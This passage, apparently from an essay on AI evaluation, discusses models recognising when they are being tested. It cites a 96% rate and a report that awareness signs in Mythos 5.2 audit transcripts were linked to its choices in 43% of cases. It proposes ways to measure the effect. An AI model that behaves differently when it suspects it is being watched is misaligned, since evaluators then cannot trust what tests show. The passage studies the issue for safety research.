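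The model could arrive at this suspicion by asking why anyone would set up such a situation, which means inferring another person's intentions. But it may only have recognised features that many tests share, as a student can recognise an exam question without thinking about the examiner. The 96% figure is consistent with both explanations. Testers could learn more by writing scenarios that look alike but measure different things, then checking whether the model can tell what each one is for.

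A model can also consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for signs of this awareness inside Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, those signs were connected to a specific choice the model made, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

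A figure as high as 96% makes that effect difficult to measure. A model would fail to consider that it might be in a test in only about forty of a thousand runs. Those forty would probably be unusual in other ways too, so they would be a poor guide to how the model behaves when it isn't expecting a test.

The figure also doesn't show where the ability came from. The model could have learned about AI evaluations from text during pretraining, or become familiar with test-like situations during later training. Anthropic could investigate by giving the same scenarios to copies of the model saved at each stage of training, as Rivière and colleagues did with Olmo 2, using false-belief passages.
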